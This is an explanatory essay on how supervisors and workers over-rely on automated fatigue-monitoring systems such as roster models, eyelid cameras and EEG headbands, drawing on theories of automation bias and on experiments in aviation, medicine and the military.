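# Over-reliance on automated safety decisions, with fatigue monitoring as the main case

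## How fatigue monitoring works and where over-reliance can arise

A fatigue-monitoring system is any device or software that estimates how tired a worker is and reports the estimate to the worker, a supervisor or both. Mines, railways, airlines and trucking fleets use these systems to help decide whether a person is fit for duty, meaning physically and mentally able to do the job safely at that moment. Workers usually have their own view of their fitness, which may differ from the system's estimate. For example, a train driver might arrive at eleven in the evening for a first night shift after several days off. The driver has been awake since seven that morning and tells the supervisor that they are too tired to drive. The supervisor checks the roster software and finds a low fatigue score, which indicates that the driver is fit for duty.

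In *Can software predict fatigue?*, Whale, a modeller at the British pilots' union BALPA, writes that airlines told a number of pilots who had reported fatigue that "the fatigue model says the roster is not fatiguing". Occasionally the airline added that the pilot must be managing their rest badly. Whale gives no count, so it is hard to tell how common such replies are.

Over-reliance means giving an automated output, or the absence of an alert, more weight in a decision than its accuracy justifies. Checking a fatigue score is not necessarily over-reliance. Tired people can misjudge how tired they are, and a score might detect fatigue that they miss. Whether a supervisor relies on the score too much depends on what goes into it, which differs a lot between kinds of system.

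### What fatigue is, and why no instrument reads it directly

The International Civil Aviation Organization defines fatigue as a "physiological state of reduced mental or physical performance capability" caused by sleep loss, long wakefulness, the phase of the body clock or workload. *Biomathematical Fatigue Models* (Branford, Lowe and colleagues, 2014), a guide for Australia's aviation regulator, uses this definition.

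Each of these causes can occur without the others. Someone who has slept eight hours can still be sleepy at 04:00, because sleepiness peaks between about 03:00 and 05:00. In one study that Branford and colleagues cite, drivers who had slept five hours or less were 2.7 times as likely to crash as those who had slept longer. Dull work adds to fatigue. According to the rail regulator ORR, British inspectors who looked at how railways manage driver fatigue listed repetitive routes as a factor, along with long night turns and high vacancy levels.

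Fatigue monitoring uses instruments to measure a cause of fatigue, such as hours worked, or a consequence, such as drooping eyelids or slow reactions. Software then infers how fatigued the person is. A breathalyser can test for drunkenness more directly because a single substance causes it and is present in the breath, but fatigue has no equivalent substance. *Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables* (Adão Martins, Annaheim and colleagues, 2021), a review of 60 papers, concludes that no gold-standard measure of fatigue exists.

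Without a standard measure of fatigue, researchers often test devices against self-report, a worker's own statement about being tired or fit. Adão Martins and colleagues recommend questionnaires and rating scales for this purpose but consider them useless for continuous monitoring. So a supervisor who trusts a device over a worker's statement may be trusting it over the measure its developers tested it against. Either the device or the worker could still be right on a given night. Self-report may be less reliable at work than in a sleep laboratory, because workers can lose overtime by admitting they are sleepy.

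### Roster models

*Choosing the "Right" Fatigue Monitoring and Detection Technology* (Wong, Retzer and Cauda, 2021), written for the US workplace-health institute NIOSH, divides the technologies on the market into those that predict fatigue and those that detect it. Roster models, also called biomathematical fatigue models, predict average fatigue from working hours, time of day and estimated sleep, without measuring the person.

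A planner enters the start and finish times of each shift into a fatigue model, plus any time-zone changes for aircrew. The model estimates when a typical person working those shifts would sleep, and for how long. It then predicts alertness by combining sleep pressure, which builds up over the hours awake and falls off exponentially during sleep, with the body clock, which follows a sine wave of roughly 24 hours. The sleep researcher Alexander Borbély published this two-process scheme in 1982 to explain when people fall asleep and wake up. Others later adapted it to predict alertness and added a term for grogginess just after waking. Some models can use a record of actual sleep instead of the estimate, but FAID, the dominant model in Australian rail, does not.

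The output is a number whose meaning varies between models. Several models express it on a scale that people normally use to rate themselves. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, for instance, runs from 1 ("very alert") to 9 (fighting sleep), and the Fatigue Risk Index gives the percentage chance that fatigue will reach 7 or more on that scale. A supervisor who quotes such a figure to a driver is countering what the driver has just said with a prediction of what an average person would say.

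FAID, by contrast, scores the hours worked over the previous seven days, giving more weight to hours that people need for sleep. ITSR's *Use of bio-mathematical models in managing risks of human fatigue* (2010), a safety alert from the rail regulator in New South Wales, compares two rosters of fourteen consecutive nights. A worker on shifts from 21:30 to 05:30 reaches a peak score of 100. If the shifts start at 23:30 instead, the score levels off at 79, just under the 80 that many operators treated as the limit of safe work. Yet the same software estimates only 18 minutes' difference in sleep, with 4.3 hours on the longer shifts and 4.6 on the shorter ones. Because the score covers only seven days, it also stops rising after the first week, though the sleep loss may keep accumulating.

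ITSR also describes the situation of the driver in the opening example. After a few days off, the score for a first night shift can be low even though the person has been awake since morning.

### Cameras

Camera systems monitor the driver during the shift. Seeing Machines' *Managers Guide* (2020) describes how this works in Guardian, a system for commercial vehicles. A sensor in the cab tracks eye closure and head position. If the driver's eyes close, or nearly close, for at least 1.5 seconds while the vehicle is above a set speed, the system logs a fatigue event, vibrates the seat and sounds an alarm. A truck at 100 km/h covers about 42 metres in 1.5 seconds. The system also sends video to a monitoring centre, where an analyst checks it. Within minutes of confirming the event, the centre contacts the fleet's nominated manager, who decides whether the driver takes a break, ends the shift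 or carries on.

Other cameras calculate PERCLOS, which *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (National Academies, 2016) defines as the proportion of a time interval during which the eyes are 80 to 100 per cent closed, excluding blinks. The arithmetic can be very simple. *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* (El Sahmarany, Alkhaldi and Alzahrani, 2026) describes a webcam system that looks for runs of more than four closed-eye video frames, marks those frames 1 and the rest 0, and analyses the pattern every 30 seconds. Poor light, glasses, hats and head movements can interfere with the measurement.

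An eyelid camera reacts only to signs that have already appeared, so the absence of an alert shows that the driver's eyes have stayed open, not that the driver slept before driving. Manufacturers are trying to give warnings earlier. Seeing Machines advertises that its current Guardian estimates drowsiness continuously so that it can intervene before a microsleep, a lapse into sleep lasting seconds. *AI-Powered Monitor Aims to Catch Driver Drowsiness Earlier* (Raczon, 2026) reports that the fleet-technology company Teletrac Navman now tracks tiny eye movements for the same purpose.

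The system can also be silent because the camera has lost the driver's face. Guardian logs this as a separate "field of view" event, which a manager can look up later, but the fleet has to request immediate emails about it.

### Headbands and other wearables

Wearables record signals from the body, such as pulse, skin conductance, muscle activity or brain waves. *Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health*, a 2024 case study by the EU's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes how one product gets fatigue readings from a worker to a supervisor. The product is a 44-gram band that clips into a cap or hard hat, and its main market is mining. It records the brain's electrical activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), and an algorithm converts the frequencies in that signal into a fatigue level. The band sends this level by Bluetooth to an app in the cab, which passes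 it to a cloud platform.

The scale runs from level 1, maximum alertness, to level 5, clinically asleep. As the level rises, the display alerts the worker, who typically shifts posture or takes a break. Level 4 is the worker's last chance to deal with the fatigue alone. If the worker stays there for two minutes, the device sends an alarm to the employer, who then follows its own policy, such as ordering the worker to pull over. The algorithm includes level 5, but the display omits it on the assumption that no user will reach it. That assumption relies heavily on the earlier steps working.

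Alarms reach the worker first and the employer second. Supervisors can also open a dashboard that shows live fatigue readings and the position of each vehicle. The system sends a serial number and a fatigue level to the cloud, and the employer matches the serial number to a name. This protects privacy, but it also gives the supervisor a number without context. If a driver feels exhausted while the display shows level 2, no alarm goes off, so the driver has to tell someone.

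### Reaction-time tests before a shift

The best-known short test is the psychomotor vigilance test. In *Implementation of a psychomotor vigilance test*, a study of oil and gas truck drivers, each driver held a small box and pressed a button whenever red numbers appeared on its screen, showing the reaction time in milliseconds. The researchers cut the test from ten minutes to three to fit the drivers' schedules. The signals come at unpredictable intervals (two to five seconds in *Sleepiness and attention in sleep-clinic patients*), so the person cannot get into a rhythm.

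The score is based mainly on speed and on lapses, which are responses slow enough to suggest that attention has slipped. *Differential effects of caffeine, acute aerobic exercise, and placebo on mental fatigue* explains that the ten-minute test traditionally counts any response over 500 milliseconds as a lapse, and that researchers lowered the threshold to 355 milliseconds for the three-minute test. A response of 400 milliseconds is therefore a lapse only on the three-minute test. An employer who wants a pass or fail result also has to decide how many lapses count as a fail.

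Unlike a roster model, the test measures the person, but only for the few minutes it takes. Someone who passes at 10 p.m. may be fatigued by 4 a.m. The 2019 *Review of Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology* from Australia's truck regulator, the NHVR, classes such tests as pre-work checks that are unsuitable for monitoring people during work.

### Two kinds of disagreement

Any of these systems can contradict a worker, either by clearing someone who reports fatigue or by flagging someone who reports being fit. When the system clears someone who reports fatigue, the most important factor is how often it misses real fatigue. When it flags someone who reports being fit, the main factors are how often it raises false alarms and how well tired people know that they are tired. Wrongly overruling a report of fatigue puts a tired person at the controls, while wrongly standing down a rested worker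 loses a shift and some goodwill.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) runs a confidential scheme that publishes workers' concerns with the operator's reply. One rail report, *Train crew rostering and fatigue management*, published in February 2026, includes a claim that night shifts ended around midday, with the next shift starting at 06:30 the following morning. The operator replied that its rostering algorithms took FAID fatigue scores into account and that it had found no evidence for the claim.

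By contrast, ATSB's *Fatigue management of driver only operations* (2023) describes a depot that allegedly disregarded high scores. Reporters listed drivers with scores between 82 and 92 who had allegedly been sent out alone, although the depot's own rule required a second crew member from 80 upwards. The operator said that all those trains had carried two people and that no crew had contacted supervisors about high fatigue, thereby weighing the lack of reports against the scores. Loco Express, a union site, complains more bluntly in *Fatigue management within RailCorp* that the company still rosters drivers with scores above 100 and then merely asks them if they are ok.

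Together, these cases suggest that a company may keep trains running by relying on the fatigue score when the crew complain and on the crew's own judgement when the score is high. This is only a suspicion, because the accounts come from unions and anonymous reporters, and the two operators who replied to the ATSB dispute them. But it is a reason to doubt that over-reliance always comes from simply trusting a machine.

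One operator has tried to remove the choice between a worker's own judgement and a fatigue tool's result. According to its reply in the ATSB's *New fatigue management system*, published in November 2025, workers rate how alert they feel when they sign on, and a tool separately calculates a green, amber or red result from their recent sleep and the hours they will have been awake by the end of the shift. The more restrictive of the two applies, so neither can override a warning from the other. The operator concedes that workers can still enter false answers. The worker who raised the concern says that leaders mostly sign people on at amber without extra precautions, which the operator denies.

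### Terms for trusting a system too much or too little

*Fatigue and its contribution to railway incidents* (2015), from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, uses the word over-reliance for railways' use of Fatigue Index scores to decide whether individuals were fit for duty. Railways did this during rostering, at the time of an incident and in the investigation afterwards. RSSB also criticised them for using the index to calculate average fatigue over a whole roster pattern instead of fatigue on the individual shift, because an average is little help in judging whether one person is fit on a particular night.

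Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The supervisor in the opening example shows this bias if a low score makes the driver's sixteen hours awake seem less important than they would have seemed without a score.

Complacency means checking an automated system too rarely because it has usually been right. For example, a control-room operator at a mine might radio every truck driver at three in the morning, then drop the habit after an uneventful year with fatigue cameras. The operator would be complacent even if every driver were awake.

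People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a driver's reflective glasses interfere with the camera, so no alarm sounds when the driver nods off, and nobody calls. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong output despite available evidence against it, as when a manager ends a driver's shift over an alert while the video plainly shows open eyes. The same misleading score can lead to either error. The supervisor makes an omission error if the tired train driver keeps quiet and nobody asks, and a commission error if the driver speaks up but the supervisor sends them out because of the score.

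Disuse is the opposite problem, in which people ignore or disable a system that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause, and both Wong and colleagues and EU-OSHA warn that workers stop responding to frequent alerts. Dislike of being watched is another. RNZ (2023) reported that some drivers in an Auckland bus trial ripped out the cameras or turned them so that they could not record yawning. Disuse by drivers can then lead to over-reliance by managers, who may not know about the disabled cameras and assume that a night without alerts was safe.

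### Over-reliance by the worker and by the supervisor

Over-reliance here means trusting the device's output over one's own feeling of sleepiness. A worker with heavy eyelids might keep driving because the headband shows level 2, or push through the last hour because they expect the seat to vibrate if anything goes wrong. The headband's developer intended the opposite. EU-OSHA describes the product as built on the idea that workers are best able to discern their own fatigue, with the alerts there to help them do it.

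A supervisor may be hundreds of kilometres away, with only the score or a phone call from a monitoring centre to go on. That call can sound more conclusive than it is, because an analyst who confirms a fatigue event has seen that the driver's eyes closed but knows little about how the driver slept. Supervisors usually over-rely on the system by using its output instead of talking to the worker. They also have the authority to impose that mistake on a worker who has not made it, as happened to the pilots who were told they should be fine.

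The regulator ITSR told rail operators not to use outputs based on averages to judge an individual's fitness for duty, and added that telling workers their own FAID score does little to control fatigue. ORR, another regulator, says that staff who are too fatigued to work should continue to report it. That advice only works if reports affect decisions. Workers who expect the score to override their reports may stop reporting fatigue, and a supervisor who hears no complaints then has one more reason to believe the score.

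## Theories of why people defer to an automated verdict

A supervisor in a mine's control room sees a low fatigue score and no camera alerts for a truck driver. The driver sounds slow and answers vaguely on the radio, but the supervisor lets them keep driving.

Psychologists have several explanations for decisions like this. The supervisor may have been too busy to notice how the driver sounded, or may have trusted the software more than their own judgment. They may have used the score as a shortcut. After years of using scores, they may no longer be able to tell a tired driver from a bored one. They may also have noticed that the driver sounded tired and still followed the score, because they could be blamed for overruling it. The remedy depends on the explanation, because extra staff would help a busy supervisor but not one who fears blame.

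### Limited attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems, and proposes that attention plays a large part in both. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything, so they look most often at whatever seems most likely to go wrong. They check a fatigue monitoring system less often when it has been right for months. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

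On this account, a supervisor dealing with a breakdown and a shift handover may hear the slow voice without noticing that it is slow, but would probably notice on a quiet night. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, reports a similar pattern in the laboratory. People whose only task was to monitor a system caught almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks caught fewer.

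It is unclear whether sleep loss makes complacency worse. A tired driver has less attention to spare, and driving takes up most of it. Noticing that the truck has drifted twice in ten minutes also takes attention, so a driver whose headband gives no alert may stop keeping track. But people who know they are tired may also make an extra effort to check things.

### Trust and self-confidence

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it can differ from trust. For example, a supervisor may follow a score they distrust because company rules require it.

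John Lee and Neville Moray argued that people hand a task to a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own ability. Lee tested this in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) with people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could choose between automatic and manual control. Trust and self-confidence, combined with individual biases for or against automation, accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in their use of the automatic controllers.

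If this is right, two equally busy supervisors with the same opinion of the software will act differently when one of them has driven trucks for ten years, because the former driver has some confidence in their own judgment when they disagree with the score. A supervisor who is 300 kilometres away and has never met the driver being monitored has very little.

A tired worker who has learnt to doubt their own judgement at 4 a.m. may defer to the device, while one who feels fine may dismiss its alarm. The device's output can also lower a worker's confidence. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on safety engineers who use AI, Siddique (2026) argues that engineers tend to doubt themselves when they find a hazard the AI left out. Similarly, a driver who feels exhausted while the headband shows level 2 may wonder if they are just bored.

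In Lee's simulated plant, faults changed people's trust over several trials, so people could partly correct misplaced trust. Fatigue monitoring gives supervisors much less to learn from. Most tired drivers do not crash on any given night, so a supervisor who wrongly clears one will usually see the driver return safely, which looks like another success for the score. Trust in a fatigue score could therefore grow for years with little connection to its accuracy.

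### Mental shortcuts

Mosier and Skitka, the psychologists who introduced the term automation bias, argued that people use automated outputs as a shortcut. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a description from this literature of the output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". A supervisor can read a fatigue score in a second but has to talk to the driver to find out how they slept, so the supervisor might take the shortcut even with nothing else to do. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists using AI, notes that researchers have observed automation bias in people with a single task, which is hard to explain by competition for attention alone.

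Rosbach and colleagues also discuss anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information we receive. Even an irrelevant number can pull a later estimate towards it, so a supervisor who sees the fatigue score first may end up close to it even if they distrust it. A supervisor who speaks to the driver before opening the software should be less affected.

A score can also narrow the questions a supervisor asks. Siddique says that engineers reviewing an AI's list of hazards spend most of their effort (perhaps 60 to 70 per cent, by Siddique's own estimate) checking the listed hazards, and too little looking for others. A supervisor with a roster score may likewise check that the shift times are correct and never ask whether a worker has a new baby at home.

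For a tired worker the appeal of a shortcut is easy to see, because effort is what they have least of.

### Loss of the skill needed to check

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation takes away the practice a person needs to supervise it. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched an automatic process and took over when it failed. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely need. Bainbridge worried that the operators of her day were relying on skills they had learned during the years of manual control, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

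The same could happen to supervisors. Someone who spent years deciding from a driver's face and voice whether to send them home can compare the score with their own impression, but a successor who started after the software arrived may not have a reliable impression of their own. This kind of over-reliance would build up over years as experienced staff retired, and a lighter workload on a given night would not reduce it.

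Bainbridge also cited vigilance studies to argue that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a reliable system for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect those events instead, but only while it works. Making operators keep a log does little to help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as a supervisor may do when copying forty fatigue scores onto a sign-on sheet.

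Companies install automation because it does a job better than a person, then ask a person to judge whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her objection applies strongly to EEG headbands, because nobody can look at a driver and tell whether their brain waves match level 2. It is weaker for roster scores, because the supervisor does not have to redo the calculation, only learn something the software lacks, such as when the driver woke up.

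Tired workers may know how to check a device but be unable to do so when they need to. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a Washington State University experiment which suggests that sleep deprivation makes it harder to adapt to the unexpected. Workers don't expect a device that has always worked to fail, so fatigue may make it harder for them to respond when it does.

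### Why greater reliability can make errors harder to catch

Improving a system reduces its errors, but people may then catch a smaller share of those that remain. Suppose a supervisor receives 1,000 fatigue scores, of which 100 are badly wrong. The supervisor checks 80 per cent of the scores and catches every error in them, so 20 errors get through. An upgrade then cuts the wrong scores to 30. The supervisor is impressed and now checks only 10 per cent, so 27 errors get through, more than before.

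These numbers are invented, and a bigger improvement would change the result. If the upgrade left only 10 wrong scores, 9 would get through, fewer than the original 20. But the supervisor would still catch only one error in ten instead of eight in ten. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

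Supervisors check a reliable system less often and, having rarely seen it fail, may not recognise a failure. The remaining errors may also be less obvious. Everyone soon learns that a crude camera fails whenever a driver wears sunglasses, but a better camera might fail only for a few drivers, in conditions nobody has identified. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Few employers seem likely to prioritise training for a system that rarely causes them trouble.

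### Incentives to follow the number

A supervisor may notice that a driver is tired but still defer to the score for practical reasons. This explanation is based more on reasoning about incentives, which are easy to identify, than on measurements.

One theory is that people defer to a fatigue score because it leaves a record, while a supervisor's impression that a driver sounded slow usually does not. If a supervisor lets a driver work because of a score of 62 against a limit of 80, and the driver crashes, the supervisor can show the score to an investigator. A supervisor who stands the same driver down has to justify the lost shift with only an impression.

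Fear of blame is also likely to make supervisors reluctant to overrule the system, whether by standing down a driver with a low score or by clearing one with a high score. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equal. Leaving a score in place can pass for inaction, whereas overruling it is a decision attributed to one person.

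Production pressure encourages deference only when the automated verdict lets work continue. Stopping a truck costs money whatever the fatigue score, so a supervisor under pressure has reason to accept low scores and challenge high ones. If the disputed allegations from Australian railways are true, production pressure explains them better than trust or fear of blame does.

Managers can also make inattention more likely. Siddique argues that when managers see AI produce a preliminary safety analysis in minutes, they press engineers to finish their own work faster. A mine that installs cameras might similarly give each supervisor more trucks to watch.

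Finally, people may defer because they share responsibility and nobody feels that checking is their job. When a camera system is backed by a remote monitoring centre, the driver may take the absence of an alarm as approval. The analyst sees only the clips that the system sends, and the manager assumes that a really tired driver would have said so. Each relies on a check that the others may not be making. The driver may also want the overtime, and a good score makes it easier to keep driving.

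A company could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Giving supervisors fewer trucks should help if they defer because they are short of attention, and hiding the score until they have spoken to the driver should help if the score anchors their judgment. Neither change would do much for supervisors who fear blame, but promising not to discipline anyone for standing a driver down might help. Supervisors who have lost the skill of judging fatigue would need practice, and any improvement could take months.

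### When deference is rational

If a system's estimates are more accurate than the supervisor's or the worker's judgement, following it will produce fewer errors than overruling it, though it will still be wrong on some nights. Rejecting a correct output can be disastrous too. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

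There is also evidence that people often take too little advice. Rosbach and colleagues describe a common measure of how far advice moves a person's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a supervisor rates a driver 7 on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, the software predicts 3, and the supervisor settles on 5, the weight of advice is (5 − 7) ÷ (3 − 7), or 0.5. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, a weight of 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the first estimate, yet people give advice a weight of about 0.3 on average. The best weight rises with the accuracy of the advice. If the software's errors have half the variance of the supervisor's and are independent of them, the best weight is two-thirds.

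Fatigue scores are often not independent of the supervisor's own judgement. A supervisor who knows the driver's shift times has already considered much of the information a roster model uses, so moving their estimate halfway towards the model's score partly counts the same hours twice.

Infrequent checking can also be reasonable. Lee and See report Moray's argument that it can be optimal, because each check takes time or effort and failures may be rare. A supervisor who seldom checks is therefore not necessarily complacent. But asking a driver how they slept takes a minute, and a driver who falls asleep can kill people, so it is probably worth asking at least sometimes.

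It is rational to rely on a system to the extent that it is accurate for the decision at hand. Lee and See use "calibration" for this match between trust and capability, and they add that trust should be specific to each function. A roster model might be good at comparing two rosters but poor at judging how tired one driver is tonight. It is hard to tell from a single outcome whether someone relies on the system too much, because a sensible decision can end in a crash and a reckless one in a safe shift.

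The information that changes a supervisor's mind helps show whether they rely on a roster score rationally. If the score clears a driver, a supervisor who relies on it rationally would reconsider on learning that the driver has been awake for sixteen hours, because the software does not have that fact. They would give less weight to learning that the driver has worked five nights in a row, because the score already includes those nights. They would also take high scores as seriously as low ones if the two are equally accurate. A supervisor who over-relies on the score would send the driver out regardless of what they learned.

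A tired worker can hardly reason through all this at 4 a.m., but can settle some of it in advance. If false alarms are rare enough, a driver who decides before the shift to stop whenever the camera alarm sounds is relying on it rationally, even if they never question an alarm during the night. Treating the absence of an alarm as permission to keep driving would still be over-reliance, because the camera reacts only once the driver's eyes begin to close.

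## Experiments on people given wrong automated advice

Researchers measure over-reliance by giving people an automated aid that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow its advice. The researchers know the right answer to each task, so they can tell whether following the advice was sensible or a mistake, which is rarely possible in a control room.

Most of these experiments come from aviation and medicine. None of those described here used a fatigue monitor, so they can only suggest how a supervisor might treat a low score.

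### Students monitoring a simulated flight

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students beforehand that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

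Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, while students without an aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught every one by checking the gauges or map. Of these students, 23 per cent followed all six wrong instructions and only one student followed none.

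Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided students. They gained on the 88 events that the aid handled properly. On the 12 that it got wrong, they responded correctly to between five and six, while the unaided students got nearly all of them right. The total might be a fair measure of the aid if all 100 events mattered equally, but it would be a poor way to judge a fatigue camera if the few drivers it missed were the ones who crashed.

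The students underestimated how many events the aid announced. On average they guessed about 81 per cent, when the true figure was 94 per cent. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. So if supervisors already regard watching for tiredness as the software's job, telling them that a fatigue score is less accurate than they think may not change much.

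The participants were students earning course credit on an unfamiliar task, and they faced no consequences for mistakes. Professionals might be more careful.

### Professional pilots

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

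The pilots knew the right procedure but did not follow it. A supervisor who sincerely says they always talk to a driver before relying on the fatigue score may also be wrong about what they do.

Another simulator study that Aviation Today mentions compared ways of running a checklist. Seventy-five per cent of the crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those who used a traditional paper checklist.

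False memories can hide this kind of error afterwards. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that they were likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. Similarly, after a crash, a supervisor might sincerely but wrongly recall that the driver sounded alert, because the fatigue score had led them to expect it.

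### Doctors and decision aids

Medical researchers often count "negative consultations", in which a clinician starts with the right answer and changes it to a wrong one after seeing the aid's advice. This count leaves out mistakes the clinician would have made anyway. The usual reference is Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review of clinical decision aids. According to Rosbach and colleagues, it gives rates of 6 to 11 per cent across several medical fields. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a later meta-analysis in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely.

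Some experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers wrote themselves. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build up trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

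Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the automated suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so experience helped, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Both drops are measured from performance with correct suggestions rather than from unaided reading, so they include any help the correct suggestions gave.

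Wrong advice seems to have done less damage in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography experiment. Participants interpreted images, then saw an AI's yes-or-no answer and a heatmap of the image areas that led to it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On those figures, the AI would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26 per cent of the time (4.8 ÷ 18.2). Students gained 13.0 points from right advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, so for them the AI would have to be right more than about 42 per cent of the time.

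Both standards are low, and an aid could meet them while misleading a fair number of people. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Students' accuracy rose overall but fell by 3.4 points on the images that showed disease.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar pattern in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect support made them less accurate than they had been without AI.

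### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology. All but three were qualified pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories use this estimate to decide whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing. Two weeks later, the participants assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

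The AI was a working detection program that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the researchers did not need to plant any.

For the main count, an estimate was correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the level required for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 560 aided estimates, the experts switched to the AI's side of 25 per cent 67 times. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a right answer 38 times, the latter in about 7 per cent of all aided estimates.

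The experts' estimates nevertheless got closer to the truth on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Both results can hold because a more accurate estimate can still fall on the wrong side of a cut-off. If the true figure is 27 per cent and the cut-off is 25, an expert who moves from 45 to 24 cuts the error from 18 points to 3 but now classifies the sample wrongly. Fatigue scores also have cut-offs, so a roster model could improve supervisors' general sense of how tired people are and still lead them to clear more people near the limit who should not be cleared.

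The 7 per cent figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all the aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher among cases where the expert started out right and the AI was wrong. However, the unaided round always came first, and no comparison group did the second round unaided. People often judge the same image differently the second time, so a few of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI.

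There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The counts are small, and the researchers report these results only descriptively. If the same happened in a busy control room, supervisors would not defer to bad scores more often, but they would make larger mistakes when they did.

Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression model to work out how much the experts' final estimates depended on their own earlier estimates and on the AI's. The weights were 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. Under time pressure, they were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. Poor AI estimates still influenced the experts, though less strongly.

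More experienced people relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up through four bands of experience. People who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, and having the AI made them more confident in general, from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. Confidence in a decision made with a score on the screen is therefore weak evidence that the person has checked it.

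### Military cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each plane was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep their answer or change it. Errors in the advice occurred at random. A label described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

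The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all trials in these rounds, including those with correct advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

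Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets also identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers. It makes sense for someone who is guessing to take advice, so some of what the paper counts as automation bias in the public may have been reasonable. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The public survey also took place in 2022, three years before the cadets', when people had less experience of AI.

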